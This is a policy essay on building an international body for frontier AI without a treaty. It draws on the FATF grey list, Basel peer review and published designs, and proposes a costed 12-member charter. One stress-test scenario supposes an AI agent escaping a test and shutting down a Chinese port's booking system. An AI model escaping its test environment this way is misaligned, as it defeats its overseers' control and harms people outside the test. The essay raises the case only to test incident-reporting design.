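Experts from other countries and international organizations first compared the country's laws with the Forty Recommendations. In late 2019 they visited to see how well those laws worked, and interviewed officials, police and banks. They graded the country on each recommendation, using four grades from compliant to non-compliant. They also rated it on eleven outcomes, such as whether the police seize criminals' money.

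The team then sent the government a draft, argued with it over the grades and took the report to the members' plenary meeting, where any member could question it. The task force published the report in October 2021. South Africa had one of the two lower grades on 20 of the 40 recommendations and one of the two lower ratings on all eleven outcomes, which was bad enough to start a review for possible listing.

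A country in this position normally gets about a year to fix the problems before the members decide whether to list it. South Africa's parliament passed two laws in December 2022 that fixed many of the legal problems, but the laws were not evidence that prosecutors were catching anyone. In February 2023 the task force put the country on its "grey list" of countries under increased monitoring, and the government committed itself to 22 specific actions.

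From then on, South Africa reported its progress before each plenary, three times a year. When the members judged all 22 actions complete, a team visited to check, and in October 2025 the plenary took the country off the list. A country that refuses to cooperate can be put on the blacklist. Of the countries on it, only Iran and North Korea have ever faced a call for countermeasures, under which banks restrict or stop business with them.

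An AI body could copy several parts of this process: the public grades, the exact steps a government must take to get off the list, and the on-site checks of the results. But it would need to move faster. South Africa's case took about six years from the first visit to the delisting, and several generations of AI models would be released in that time.

### What listing does to laws and money

The political scientist Julia Morse gave the usual explanation of the list's power in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019). Governments compete for capital, and banks and investors use the list as a sign of risk. If they lend or invest less, the listed government has a reason to change its laws even without sanctions from other governments. Morse found that listed countries were quicker than others to criminalize terrorist financing as the standards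 require.

Whether money really leaves is less certain.

| Study | Countries | Estimated effect of listing |
|---|---|---|
| Morse | 10 listed countries, 2010–2015 | Cross-border bank liabilities about 15 percent lower |
| Case-Ruchala and Nance | All 47 listed countries from the same period | No clear effect on bank liabilities or portfolio investment |
| Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* | 89 mostly emerging and developing economies, 2000–2017 | Capital inflows lower by 7.6 percent of GDP |
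| Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* | Several sets of data on cross-border flows | Inflows lower by 1.3 to 2.6 percent of quarterly GDP |

Case-Ruchala and Nance reran Morse's analysis and found that missing data had excluded 37 of the 47 listed countries. To include them, they had to drop her control variables, such as economic growth, and the effect she had found disappeared. Dropping controls can hide an effect, but her result hardly changed when they dropped the controls and kept only the original ten listed countries. The disagreement therefore seems to come mainly from which countries were included.

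Kida and Paetzold, writing for the IMF, had the opposite problem, because dozens of factors affect capital flows and researchers disagree on which to control for. They used lasso, a machine learning method that selects the relevant variables from a long list. They found that direct investment, portfolio investment and other inflows each fell by about 3 percent of GDP or slightly more. Lagarda and Verastegui, at the Inter-American Development Bank, combined a similar method with a comparison of flows just before and after the announcement, and found a smaller drop.

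Both estimates use quarterly GDP. For a country with a yearly GDP of $100 billion, the IMF figure means $1.9 billion less in a quarter, and the newer one means $325 million to $650 million less. The newer figure seems the safer guide because it comes from a study designed more carefully to separate the effect of the listing from what investors already knew. But it leaves out money that left before the announcement, so the full cost of being under review could be higher.

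Officials may also act because they expect losses, even if those losses never come. Case-Ruchala and Nance point out that most insiders consider the lists necessary, whatever the statistics show. A finance minister who believes that investors will leave has good reason to hurry a bill through parliament. This kind of pressure takes few resources to apply, but it probably works less well on a government that has the economists to assess the threat and the market power to defy it.

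### Compliance on paper, and who pays for it

A government can pass the right law and then not apply it. In 2022 the task force reported that 76 percent of the jurisdictions it had assessed had satisfactory laws, up from 36 percent in 2012, but that most were far weaker at applying them. It has responded by grading outcomes as well as laws, and its latest round of reviews gives outcomes more weight. This is an improvement, though a government can also learn to bring prosecutions to satisfy the inspectors. Lagarda and Verastegui note that their results concern financial flows and don't show that listing reduces money laundering.

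Poor countries have a stronger complaint. Lagarda and Verastegui found that the loss of inflows occurred mainly in emerging and developing economies, which recovered only 40 to 70 percent of it after delisting. This may be partly because a foreign bank can close an account in a day but takes much longer to rebuild a relationship. The people who lose a loan or a cheap way to receive money from relatives abroad usually had no part in writing the laws. In 2024 the task force changed its criteria to focus on its own members, on rich countries and on larger financial centres, and gave the least developed countries more time. That should reduce the harm, but some is unavoidable because Morse's mechanism works by making banks and investors do less business with listed countries.

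The third criticism is that powerful countries escape the task force's pressure. The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and J. C. Sharman tested this by sending thousands of emails under invented names to firms that set up companies for clients. Nearly half of the firms that replied did not ask for proper identification. Firms in small tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries, and American firms were among the worst. Defenders of the task force can answer that it has listed its own members, including Iceland, Turkey and South Africa, though none of them is a great power.

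### Bank regulators, summit pledges and a laboratory test

The Basel Committee puts pressure on its members by publishing grades for how closely their banking rules match the common standard. Since 2012, teams of supervisors from other countries have compared each member's rules with that standard line by line. They rated China's capital rules compliant in 2013, after Chinese regulators had corrected several of them during the review. In 2014 they rated the American rules largely compliant and the EU's materially non-compliant, the second-lowest of four grades.

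These reviewers and the officials they assess do the same job and accept the same evidence, so the officials can make many corrections without involving a minister. Countries also have a reason to comply because their banks need access to foreign markets. In 2012 the Federal Reserve let ICBC, China's largest bank, buy a bank in the United States only after finding that Chinese authorities supervised ICBC properly.

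Peer pressure had much less effect on the EU, which kept its most criticized exceptions, including easier rules for loans to small businesses, because European governments wanted them. The United States then missed the agreed date of January 2023 for the last part of the post-crisis rules. The EU and the United Kingdom postponed parts of their own, partly so that their banks would not be at a disadvantage. A body for frontier AI should expect the same, because if the United States or China delays a common test, the other will probably wait too.

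Even less happens when a government breaks a summit promise. Researchers led from the University of Toronto grade G7 and G20 members on selected commitments, but a bad score brings a few critical articles at most. They give +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance and −1 for failure, then convert the average to a percentage. Over the years the G7 has scored roughly 75 percent and the G20 about 70, but a government that only partly keeps every promise still gets 50. The scores also don't distinguish promises that changed a policy from promises to do what a government had already planned.

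The two frontier hosts, the United States and China, have also reviewed each other through the G20. G20 leaders promised in 2009 to phase out inefficient fossil fuel subsidies, and in 2016 the two countries published reviews of each other's subsidies, with help from other governments and the OECD. Each country chose which subsidies to list; the United States listed 16 and China nine. Many of the American tax breaks could end only with the agreement of Congress, which mostly did not give it. So the two countries can review each other on a sensitive economic subject, at least when relations are fairly good, but a review alone may not change much.

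Barrett and Dannenberg tested this in the laboratory in *An experimental investigation into 'pledge and review' in climate negotiations* (2016). As in the experiments described earlier, players paid into a common pool to avoid a disaster whose threshold they didn't know, but some groups could also review what their members promised and paid. The review made the groups' targets and the players' pledges more ambitious, but it had little effect on what players contributed.

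Real governments have reputations to protect, so review may influence them more. But the result fits the finding by Hoffman and colleagues that transparency rules alone had no measurable effect. It also means that a designer can't treat bigger AI pledges as evidence that reviewing them works.

### Who could put pressure on a frontier host?

If review alone is weak, the body needs a consequence that somebody can impose. Banks impose one for the task force. The table lists the main candidates for frontier AI.

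| Source of pressure | Who controls it | Use against China | Use against the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | American designers, factories in Taiwan and South Korea, Dutch and Japanese toolmakers | Strong, but Washington already uses it for other purposes | Very weak, since the suppliers depend on American technology and protection |
| Cloud computing | Mainly American companies; Chinese ones at home | Moderate, where Chinese developers rent computers abroad | Very weak |
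| Access to markets | Each government; the EU is the largest outside the two hosts | Moderate for paid services, weak for open-weight models | Moderate, but Washington may retaliate |
| Government purchasing | Each government | Weak abroad, strong if Beijing wants it | Weak abroad, strong if Washington wants it |
| Insurance | Private insurers and reinsurers, many of them European | Weak, since the state can cover the risk | Moderate for companies that need cover |
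| The body's own test data | The members together | Weak to moderate | Weak |

Restricting chip exports is a poor way to get China to comply with a testing agreement, even though it looks like the strongest tool available. The United States restricts China's access to chips to stay ahead, so Beijing can expect restrictions whether or not it complies. Chips could reward compliance only if Washington promised to lift some restrictions in return. China has similar leverage through rare earths, which chipmakers and many other industries need. In October 2025 it announced sweeping export controls on them, then suspended most of these weeks later as part of a trade truce. Neither country would let an international secretariat decide when to use such controls.

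Market access is more promising because third countries can use it to put pressure on companies. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover and, in serious cases, restrict the model or take it off the market. President Trump has threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules hurt American companies, so the Commission would have to be willing to risk tariffs to do this to a leading American developer.

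A simple calculation shows how large the participating markets have to be. Suppose that a safety test delays a model's release by two months everywhere, and that a developer that refuses the test loses the participating markets for a year. Its sales would otherwise be steady. Taking the test costs it two months of worldwide revenue, or one-sixth of a year's. Refusing costs it a year of revenue from the participating markets. Refusal is the worse choice if those markets bring in more than

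2 / 12 ≈ 17%

of its revenue. If the test took six months, the share would have to be above 50 percent. This is a strong argument for quick tests, since few groups of countries without the United States or China could offer an American or Chinese developer half of its income.

The developer can also get around this by releasing the model at home immediately and abroad two months later, after the test. It loses little by doing so, and foreign users get a tested model, but if the model is dangerous, people at home have already been using it for two months. If the model's weights are public, closing a market to it achieves almost nothing.

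Insurers could act without any government's permission. They might charge a developer more, or refuse to cover it, if its model had not passed the common test. They already have reason to be cautious, because one faulty model could cause thousands of claims at once. But they have too few past losses to set a sensible price, and the largest developers can cover much of their own losses. Insurance would probably have more effect on the hospitals, banks and other firms that use the models. These customers could then ask developers for a test result.

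Access to the body's data is the weakest of these tools against a frontier host, but it is the only one the body controls. Members could share detailed scores only with governments that had delivered their own in the previous round. A small institute would lose a lot by dropping out. The United States would lose less because it can test most models itself, but it would still miss results in other languages and lose influence over a method that others use. This is a modest form of the reciprocity that may explain why trade agreements work, and it penalizes only the member that stopped contributing.

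### Would a list work on the United States or China?

Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) includes the task force among the institutions with lessons for AI. Microsoft sells AI, so it has an interest in which lessons governments choose, but the comparison is reasonable given how far the task force has reached without a treaty. It is unclear whether the task force's list would affect the two countries that matter most here.

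There is no estimate of what happens when the task force lists a great power's economy, because it has not listed one since the 2010 redesign. Among the studies of capital flows, Kida and Paetzold's left out China because of its size and other unusual features, and its sample of mostly poorer economies did not include the United States. Lagarda and Verastegui's found strong effects in countries that depended heavily on foreign banks.

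In 2016 the task force's reviewers gave the United States the lowest grade for its rules on who really owns a company, because criminals could easily hide behind American shell companies. Its other grades were good enough to keep it off the list. More than four years later, after a long domestic campaign in which the bad grade was one argument, Congress passed a law requiring companies to report their owners. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from the requirement, and the country's financial markets carried on as before. Reviewers found similar gaps in China's ownership rules in 2019, and the task force did not list China either.

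A list of countries with poor AI safeguards would put even less pressure on the countries it named. A bank that drops clients in a small listed country loses a little business and avoids a possible fine from American regulators. If the United States were listed, a company that stopped using American AI models would lose many of the best tools and might fall behind its competitors, and American regulators would not fine it for continuing to use them. If China were listed, the United States might gladly act on the list, but China would then see the body as another part of American export controls and leave. Under consensus, neither country would be listed anyway, since each could block its own listing.

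The best counterargument is that governments dislike public criticism even when it has no material consequences. Austria changed its law before it had lost any money, and Chinese bank regulators corrected their rules during a review. But Austria is small, and the Chinese corrections were technical, so no leader had reason to resist them. A president who considers a model vital to national security would have more reason to resist a demand to delay it.

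A list could still work on other targets. As chips and data centres spread, a developer that wants to avoid rules might move its training to a smaller country with weak ones. That country would depend on foreign chips, capital and cloud companies, much as the task force's usual targets depend on foreign banks. The United States and China might both support such a list, because neither wants a third country to sell dangerous capabilities to terrorists. Smaller countries would rightly object that the two leading countries in AI had exempted themselves, unless both also published their own test results.

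For the frontier hosts, the body could keep a public register of models instead of states, showing which models had been given the current test, who ran it and when. Governments, insurers and business customers could ask for an entry before buying. A company that skipped the test would then lose contracts without any government having to condemn another. The staff would have to add and remove entries under fixed rules, without a vote by the members.

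## A worked charter for a frontier AI body with rival members

*International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) reviewed 49 proposals for new AI institutions, and companies and governments have added more since. Most of these proposals mix tasks that governments could begin next month with tasks that need a treaty. A designer can set aside the treaty tasks and build a charter from the rest.

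### Which published designs need a treaty

Several later designs cite *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023). Its authors include Robert Trager and Duncan Snidal, who also co-developed the classification of informal organizations. The paper describes four models. A Commission on Frontier AI would establish what scientists agree on, as the UN climate panel does. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards, help governments apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. A Frontier AI Collaborative would give poorer countries access to the technology. An AI Safety Project would give researchers computing power and models to study.

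They left the legal form open. Experts can write a report and regulators can agree on a standard without a treaty. But foreign inspectors have no right to enter a country and monitor inside its data centres. A government that lets them in will want to know that its rivals must do the same, and for how long.

Other designs copy the Financial Stability Board. Maas and Villalobos describe a proposal for a Geotechnology Stability Board, in which national AI regulators would coordinate their responses to new dangers. The Financial Stability Board already does some of this for banks. Claims Journal (2026) reported that in April 2026 the board was collecting its members' information on the risks of Anthropic's Mythos model to share more widely. In June the Financial Stability Board (2026) asked for comments on 12 sound practices for financial institutions that adopt AI. The board needed no treaty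 for this work because its members already supervise banks at home. Most AI testing institutes have no supervisory powers, so a copy of the board would need new national laws more than a treaty.

*Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025), a commentary by authors from Brookings and its European partner CEPS, opposes any central body as premature. It favors many overlapping groups and compares them to the organizations that run the internet without a central authority. If one group stalls, another can carry on. This arrangement needs no treaty, but nobody is responsible for a task that every group neglects. For example, the testing institutes dropped incident monitoring from their mission statement, and no other group was obliged to take it over.

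In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes national rules for large training runs, an international agency to check those rules, a Secure Chips Agreement and a US-led partnership to build frontier models. The pressure to comply would come from limiting imports of advanced chips to countries with certified rules. Belfield notes that many steps in the chip supply chain have one to three companies, while each of the goods on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. His first steps, such as joint tests by the institutes, need no treaty. The chip agreement needs one because exporters would have to promise to refuse sales, and importers would want a guaranteed right to buy if they complied. Trager and others made a similar proposal in 2023, with trade barriers against uncertified countries, and it needs binding terms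 for the same reason.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty under which AI safety institutes would audit models above a set amount of training computation while developers were still training them. If an institute found an unacceptable risk, the government concerned would have to pause the work. The paper treats both the United States and China as essential to the agreement. Stopping a company's most valuable project is too great a sacrifice for either government to rely on a declaration that the other would do the same.

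The proposals of 2026 are vaguer about law. In May an OpenAI executive, Chris Lehane, suggested a US-led body that would include China and resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Fox Business' *OpenAI backs creation of global AI governance body led by the U.S.* reported that it could grow out of links between the American testing centre and institutes abroad. In July Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for a US-led standards body modelled on the industry-funded regulator of American stockbrokers, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy's *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Such bodies would oversee both companies. In September, 22 political leaders asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, verify compliance and convene governments when models cross a danger threshold. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier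 AI models* did not list the United States, China, Britain or France among the signatories.

| Design | Members | Legal basis | Source of pressure | Part that needs a treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four models of 2023 | Governments, in some models with companies | Left open | Mostly left open | Intrusive monitoring, control of chips |
| Stability board | National regulators | Non-binding charter | Members' powers at home | None |
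| Network of networks | Different for each task | Mixed | None of its own | None |
| Belfield's four institutions | Allies first, rivals later | In stages | Access to chips | Chip agreement, foreign inspections |
| Conditional safety treaty | As many states as possible, including the US and China | Treaty | Duty to pause, inspections, perhaps trade | All of it |
| OpenAI's proposal | Led by the US, with China | Not stated | Not stated | Inspections, if it copies the IAEA |
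| Leaders' call | UN members | To be negotiated | Not stated | Binding verification |

Nearly all the designs that exert strong pressure of their own need a treaty. A charter without one therefore has to stick to tasks that need little pressure.

### The charter

The charter below is an illustration. Nobody has proposed it, and all its figures are assumptions.

| Clause | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
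| Members | Brazil, China, the EU, India, Indonesia, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Switzerland, the UK and the US | Both frontier hosts belong, and neither side's friends can outvote everyone else |
| Mandate | For three years: a shared glossary, one new test protocol a year and an incident desk; no rankings, release approvals or training limits | US and Chinese interests overlap most on these tasks |
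| Renewal | Outside reviewers report after 12 and 36 months; the body closes three months after the second report unless eight members, including both hosts, renew it | A useless body ends without anyone having to abolish it |
| Technical documents | Eight of 12 votes; the old version stays in use if the vote fails | One member's quarrel can't block an update |
| Admissions | Eight votes, including both hosts | New members change every later vote |
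| Budget | Eight members who together pay at least two-thirds; otherwise last year's budget continues monthly, adjusted for inflation | One host can't cut off the money, but the two together can |
| Chair | Switzerland, Kenya and Singapore, for one year each | A fixed order leaves nothing to block |
| Host organization | Singapore's AI safety institute employs the first staff, until the government grants the secretariat legal personality and immunities | Work can start before the lawyers finish |
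| Information | The sender decides who may see a document; every copy has a hidden mark; a third of the test questions never leave the secretariat | Members share more if they control circulation, and one leak doesn't ruin a test |
| Incident warning | Technical staff notify the affected government and the desk within 72 hours, or 6 hours if there is serious harm | Nobody has to wait for a minister |
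| Peer review | Experts from three other members check each member's tests and contact point once in three years; the secretariat publishes their report without a vote | A member can't bury a bad review |
| Suspension | A member that hasn't paid or run the protocol for 12 months loses its vote on documents and the budget until it catches up; for a leak, eight of the other 11 can stop its access to confidential material for a year | For the commonest failures, nobody has to vote against an ally |
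| Warnings during a suspension | Every member keeps the incident channel | Warnings matter most during a quarrel |
| Exit | Four months' written notice, with reasons; secrecy duties continue | The others can finish a test and recover their files |
| Complaints | A developer can take a disputed result or a leak to arbitration | The body's immunity keeps the developer out of court |

Six of the 12 members belong to the testing network. Five members (Brazil, China, Indonesia, Kenya and South Africa) have signed the treaty for China's AI organization. Kenya is in both groups, and neither group has the eight votes needed for a two-thirds majority. Replacing two of the other members with countries from the testing network would have given the network control of every technical vote, and China would have noticed this.

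Singapore is a plausible seat because it already hosts APEC's secretariat and its institute helped lead all three joint tests, though it has not offered to host the body. The past, present and next chairs would prepare meetings together as a troika, as *The Future of the AI Summit Series* suggests for the summits.

The four-month notice period comes from *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026). Finke estimated that a state might need to leave an agreement that caps training within four months, about as long as the fastest frontier data centre so far took to build. In a sample of 86 international agreements, roughly seven in ten had longer notice periods. This charter sets no caps, so members have less reason to leave quickly, but American and Chinese negotiators may be more willing to sign if they can.

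Each frontier host also has to name an institute to run the tests. The United States has CAISI, its testing centre. China's choice is less obvious. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the China AI Safety and Development Association as a body that Chinese experts developed partly to take part in international discussions of frontier risk. But Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* points out that at least seven Chinese ministries, agencies and security services have a stake in the subject, and that Beijing has no clearly empowered evaluator of frontier AI. The same paper calls the American evaluation process voluntary, contested and incomplete. If either institute can't commit its government to a test date, the protocol will be late regardless of the charter's terms.

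### Staff and budget

The charter provides for 20 staff at an average cost of €200,000 each. The incident desk needs six of them to keep one person on duty at all times, because a year has 8,760 hours and one employee covers about 1,600 after holidays, illness and training.

| Item | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Incident desk, 6 staff | €1.2 million |
| Test engineers, 8 staff | €1.6 million |
| Terminology, legal work and management, 6 staff | €1.2 million |
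| Computing and access to models | €0.7 million |
| Meetings and translation | €0.6 million |
| Secure premises and systems | €0.5 million |
| Audits, peer reviews and arbitration | €0.2 million |
| **Total** | **€6.0 million** |

The two frontier hosts each pay 20 percent of the annual budget, or €1.2 million, and the other ten members each pay 6 percent, or €360,000. At the start, every member also pays a fifth of its yearly share into a reserve. The reserve starts at €1.2 million, enough to cover one host's share for a year. Over three years the body costs its members €19.2 million, including the reserve.

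Equal shares for the ten members are easy to calculate but hard to defend, because Kenya would pay as much as the EU. A real scale would base each member's share on national income, up to a cap.

*World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) scored 15 AI arrangements from 0 to 5, with one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. The body set up by this charter would get all five points. The testing network got three, and China's organization got one, before its founding agreement was signed. The EU AI Act also got five, although regulators can fine developers under the Act and this body couldn't fine anyone. The score measures only formal structure, which doesn't make a body any harder for its members to ignore.

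### Three situations that would strain it

**One frontier host stops attending.** After the September summit with Xi, President Trump told reporters, "I would rather not integrate because we're leading by a lot" (The Irish Times, *Are global controls needed for AI?*, 2026). Suppose Washington stops sending delegates and money in month 14.

The remaining 11 members can still approve technical documents. On the same assumptions as in the earlier voting example, they reach eight votes 98 percent of the time. They can also pass a budget, and the reserve covers the missing €1.2 million for a year. After that, the body loses the equivalent of six posts, the number it needs to staff the incident desk. The United States automatically loses its ordinary vote after 12 months, so the members don't have to debate whether to punish it.

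No clause in the charter can bring the United States back, though. The other members can test American models on sale, but they get no ratings of unreleased ones, and a protocol that CAISI doesn't use will matter less to American developers. China may ask why it should accept reviews that the United States no longer faces. The United States also keeps its say over admissions and renewal while it is absent. Nobody can fill the body with China's friends in the meantime, but the body will close at the end of its term. The remaining members could then found another one, which would be more honest than keeping a name that implies both hosts take part.

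**A serious incident happens during a trade dispute.** In month 20, Washington has just tightened chip controls and Beijing has restricted rare earths in return. An American company's AI agent escapes from a test and shuts down a Chinese port's booking system. The company tells CAISI, whose duty officer notifies the Chinese contact and the desk in Singapore within six hours, without asking the trade negotiators first. Cancelling a round of trade talks might close the present US–China dialogue, but it doesn't close the desk, which is independent of those talks.

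This fails at the first step if the company keeps quiet and American law lets it. It can also fail at the last step, because Beijing may still use the notice as evidence for new sanctions. The desk has a record of who reported what and when, but it can't tell an accident from an attack. Its staff shouldn't try, since a wrong guess would end their usefulness to one side. If the Chinese government has already blamed Washington on television, a correct notice four hours later may change little in public, though it could still influence what Chinese officials decide in private.

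**A member publishes confidential results.** In month 26 the Chinese government publishes the body's rating of an unreleased American model because the rating shows weak safeguards. The hidden mark identifies the leaked copy within days. The other members can vote to stop China's access to confidential material, but this needs eight of the 11 votes, so four refusals would protect China. Four of the 11 have signed up to China's AI organization, and the United States has at least as many friends among them. The clause would probably work only against a member with few allies. The same weakness kept Russia off the Financial Action Task Force's lists.

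An independent arbitrator could decide such cases on the facts, but neither frontier host is likely to give one that power. Maas and Villalobos mention a proposal for an arbitration board that would also hear complaints from developers, and the charter includes this complaints role. Even if the American developer won a ruling there, its rating could still be circulating online, and it would probably send nothing more.

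Even if the leak had included the 200 circulated questions from a set of 300, the secretariat could still run the next round of the test with the 100 that nobody else had seen, while engineers wrote replacements.

Some leaks are also justified. If a withheld result shows that a model could help someone make a weapon, a member shouldn't have to break confidentiality to warn the others. Any member should be able to require the secretariat to warn all the others within two days.

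### Signs of failure after 12 and 36 months

A body like this can fail even while its meetings are well attended and its minutes are polite, so the reviewers need signs of failure they can count. The thresholds in the table are proposals, and no study shows where they should be set.

| Sign | Warning after 12 months | Warning after 36 months |
|---|---|---|
| Rank of delegates | A frontier host sends only junior officials to two meetings in a row | Either host's delegates are on average at least one grade lower than in the first year |
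| Overdue incident notices | 25 percent or more | 10 percent or more |
| Methods adopted at home | Fewer than three members use the protocol in their own tests | Fewer than eight do, or neither frontier host does |
| Funding from one member, including gifts | More than 25 percent | More than 25 percent, or an empty reserve |

The rank of delegates is a useful early sign that a government may leave, because governments often send lower-ranking delegates long before they withdraw. The reviewers should track rank only at meetings that take decisions, since a junior engineer may be more useful than a deputy minister at a technical meeting.

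Counting late notices needs the most care. A member that reports nothing has no late notices, so the reviewers should also search for incidents that became public in other ways and count each unreported one as overdue. A small number of notices can also mislead. With 12 in the first year, three late ones reach the threshold, and members that are late one time in ten would reach it by chance in about one year out of nine. One warning should therefore lead to questions. Two or more after 12 months should lead the members to revise the charter, and two or more after 36 months are a good reason to let it expire.

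Adoption at home is the closest of the four to a change in behaviour, but it is the easiest to fake. An institute can run the protocol once, file the scores and claim to have adopted it. Reviewers should ask to see a decision the scores influenced, such as a repeated test or a changed safeguard.

### Two linked bodies instead of one

The alternative is to split the work. A group of like-minded governments would develop and run tests, and rivals would warn each other of incidents through a limited channel. Kerry and colleagues argue that economic and security allies can cooperate most deeply on AI, while members of broader bodies have less common ground. They describe US–China cooperation on AI as tentative and narrow.

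Both halves already exist in rough form, as the testing network and the US–China dialogue. The Asia Society also expects the two governments to reach a layered arrangement rather than a single arms control treaty or a purely technical exchange, and expects the process to take at least one to two years.

The channel would cost €2 million a year, a third as much as the single body. The six people on the desk would account for €1.2 million, and premises, translation and legal advice for the other €0.8 million. The channel and the testing group would be linked by a common glossary, one format for notices and a rule that the testing group publishes its harmless methods in English and Chinese before adopting them, so that Chinese engineers could comment without joining. Maas and Villalobos cite research by von Ingersleben which found that American and Chinese experts readily work together on technical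 AI standards in standards organizations, while their governments are much less willing to cooperate on ethical standards.

Two bodies are better if one frontier host refuses to sit in a testing group with the other, or if the testers want to work with secret material. For example, people testing what a model knows about pathogens need to be able to show one another its dangerous answers. Separate bodies also keep a dispute in one from disrupting the other, so the incident desk could keep working if a test result leaked.

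One body is better if developers would otherwise face different tests in the American and Chinese markets. China is also more likely to use a protocol it helped write than one it could only comment on. And the split leaves out countries that belong to neither half. A runaway agent could harm Brazil or Indonesia as easily as one harmed Australia, and they wouldn't get warnings through a channel between Washington and Beijing.

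In late 2026 the two-body version is easier to start, since neither government would have to join anything new. A designer could offer both hosts the single test project described under mandates, using only public models, and choose between the two versions based on their response. The 12-member charter has a chance if both run the test, and the channel is still worth building if one refuses.

### When a treaty becomes necessary

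Some tasks need more than a charter. A binding limit on training is one, because each host would give up a possible lead and want more than a promise in return. Inspection inside laboratories or data centres is another, because inspectors need legal rights of entry and developers need protection for their secrets. A charter also can't support a duty to pause a model when foreign experts judge it dangerous, or trade barriers against countries that stay out. Members who want any of these should negotiate a separate treaty and leave the charter's modest tasks alone, so that a failed negotiation doesn't also end the warnings.

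A limit needs more than support to be workable. Scholefield and colleagues report that the limits on computation in existing proposals range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a factor of ten thousand. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes training limits and chip tracking, concedes that its plan would give up the American lead and that verification could leak sensitive information, but argues that the alternative, a race to superintelligence, is worse.

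Researchers also disagree about whether anyone could check such a limit. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says that developers' reports about themselves do not replace outside verification. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that Belfield's institutions and the conditional treaty both depend on tools that are not yet good enough for governments to rely on, such as meters inside chips and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model. Martin and Kelly are more optimistic in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), arguing that limits on development can be verified and independently audited. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by American, Chinese and European researchers, examines how verification could widen what the two countries can agree on. Since the tools for the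 strictest checks are not ready, a treaty signed soon would probably have to rely on inspectors, energy records and customs data.

The parties would also need to agree on how the limits end. Finke looked at arms control and environmental treaties and found none that said exactly when its goal would be achieved and the treaty would lapse. He recommends a fixed period during which a new organization works out when development can safely continue, with a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances. He acknowledges that developers who expect the limit to expire can spend that period preparing to race.

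A common objection to starting small is that a weak body delays a strong one. Ministers can point to the glossary and the incident desk when voters ask what they are doing about AI, and the few officials who understand the subject spend their time on protocols. The objection has some historical support, since only about one in ten of the informal bodies that Vabulas and Snidal counted had later acquired a treaty. Supporters who expect the charter to grow into a treaty organization by itself will probably be disappointed.

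But that doesn't show that the others blocked a treaty that governments would otherwise have signed. For frontier AI, a strong body is not an available option. The Irish Times reported that Trump promised at the UN in September to oppose any "globalist scheme of control", and a treaty without the United States would leave out most of the developers it was meant to cover.

A treaty also doesn't guarantee speed. The IAEA was founded by treaty in 1957. Maas and Villalobos note that it adopted its first safeguards document in 1961, took a leading role against proliferation only with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, and gained much stronger inspection powers in 1997. An AI treaty would need agreed terms, tested methods and officials who answer each other's calls, and the charter would produce these while the politics were still unfavourable. The audits in the conditional treaty would depend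 on the same institutes that run the charter's tests. Scholefield and colleagues themselves want incident reporting to begin first because they expect it to build support for stricter rules.

The reply is weaker if danger arrives quickly. Three years is a long time in AI, and a government that has just renewed a charter it is comfortable with may not want to reopen the subject. The charter can reduce this risk by letting any four members call a meeting on a treaty after a serious incident, and by requiring the 36-month review to identify the dangers the body can't handle without a treaty.
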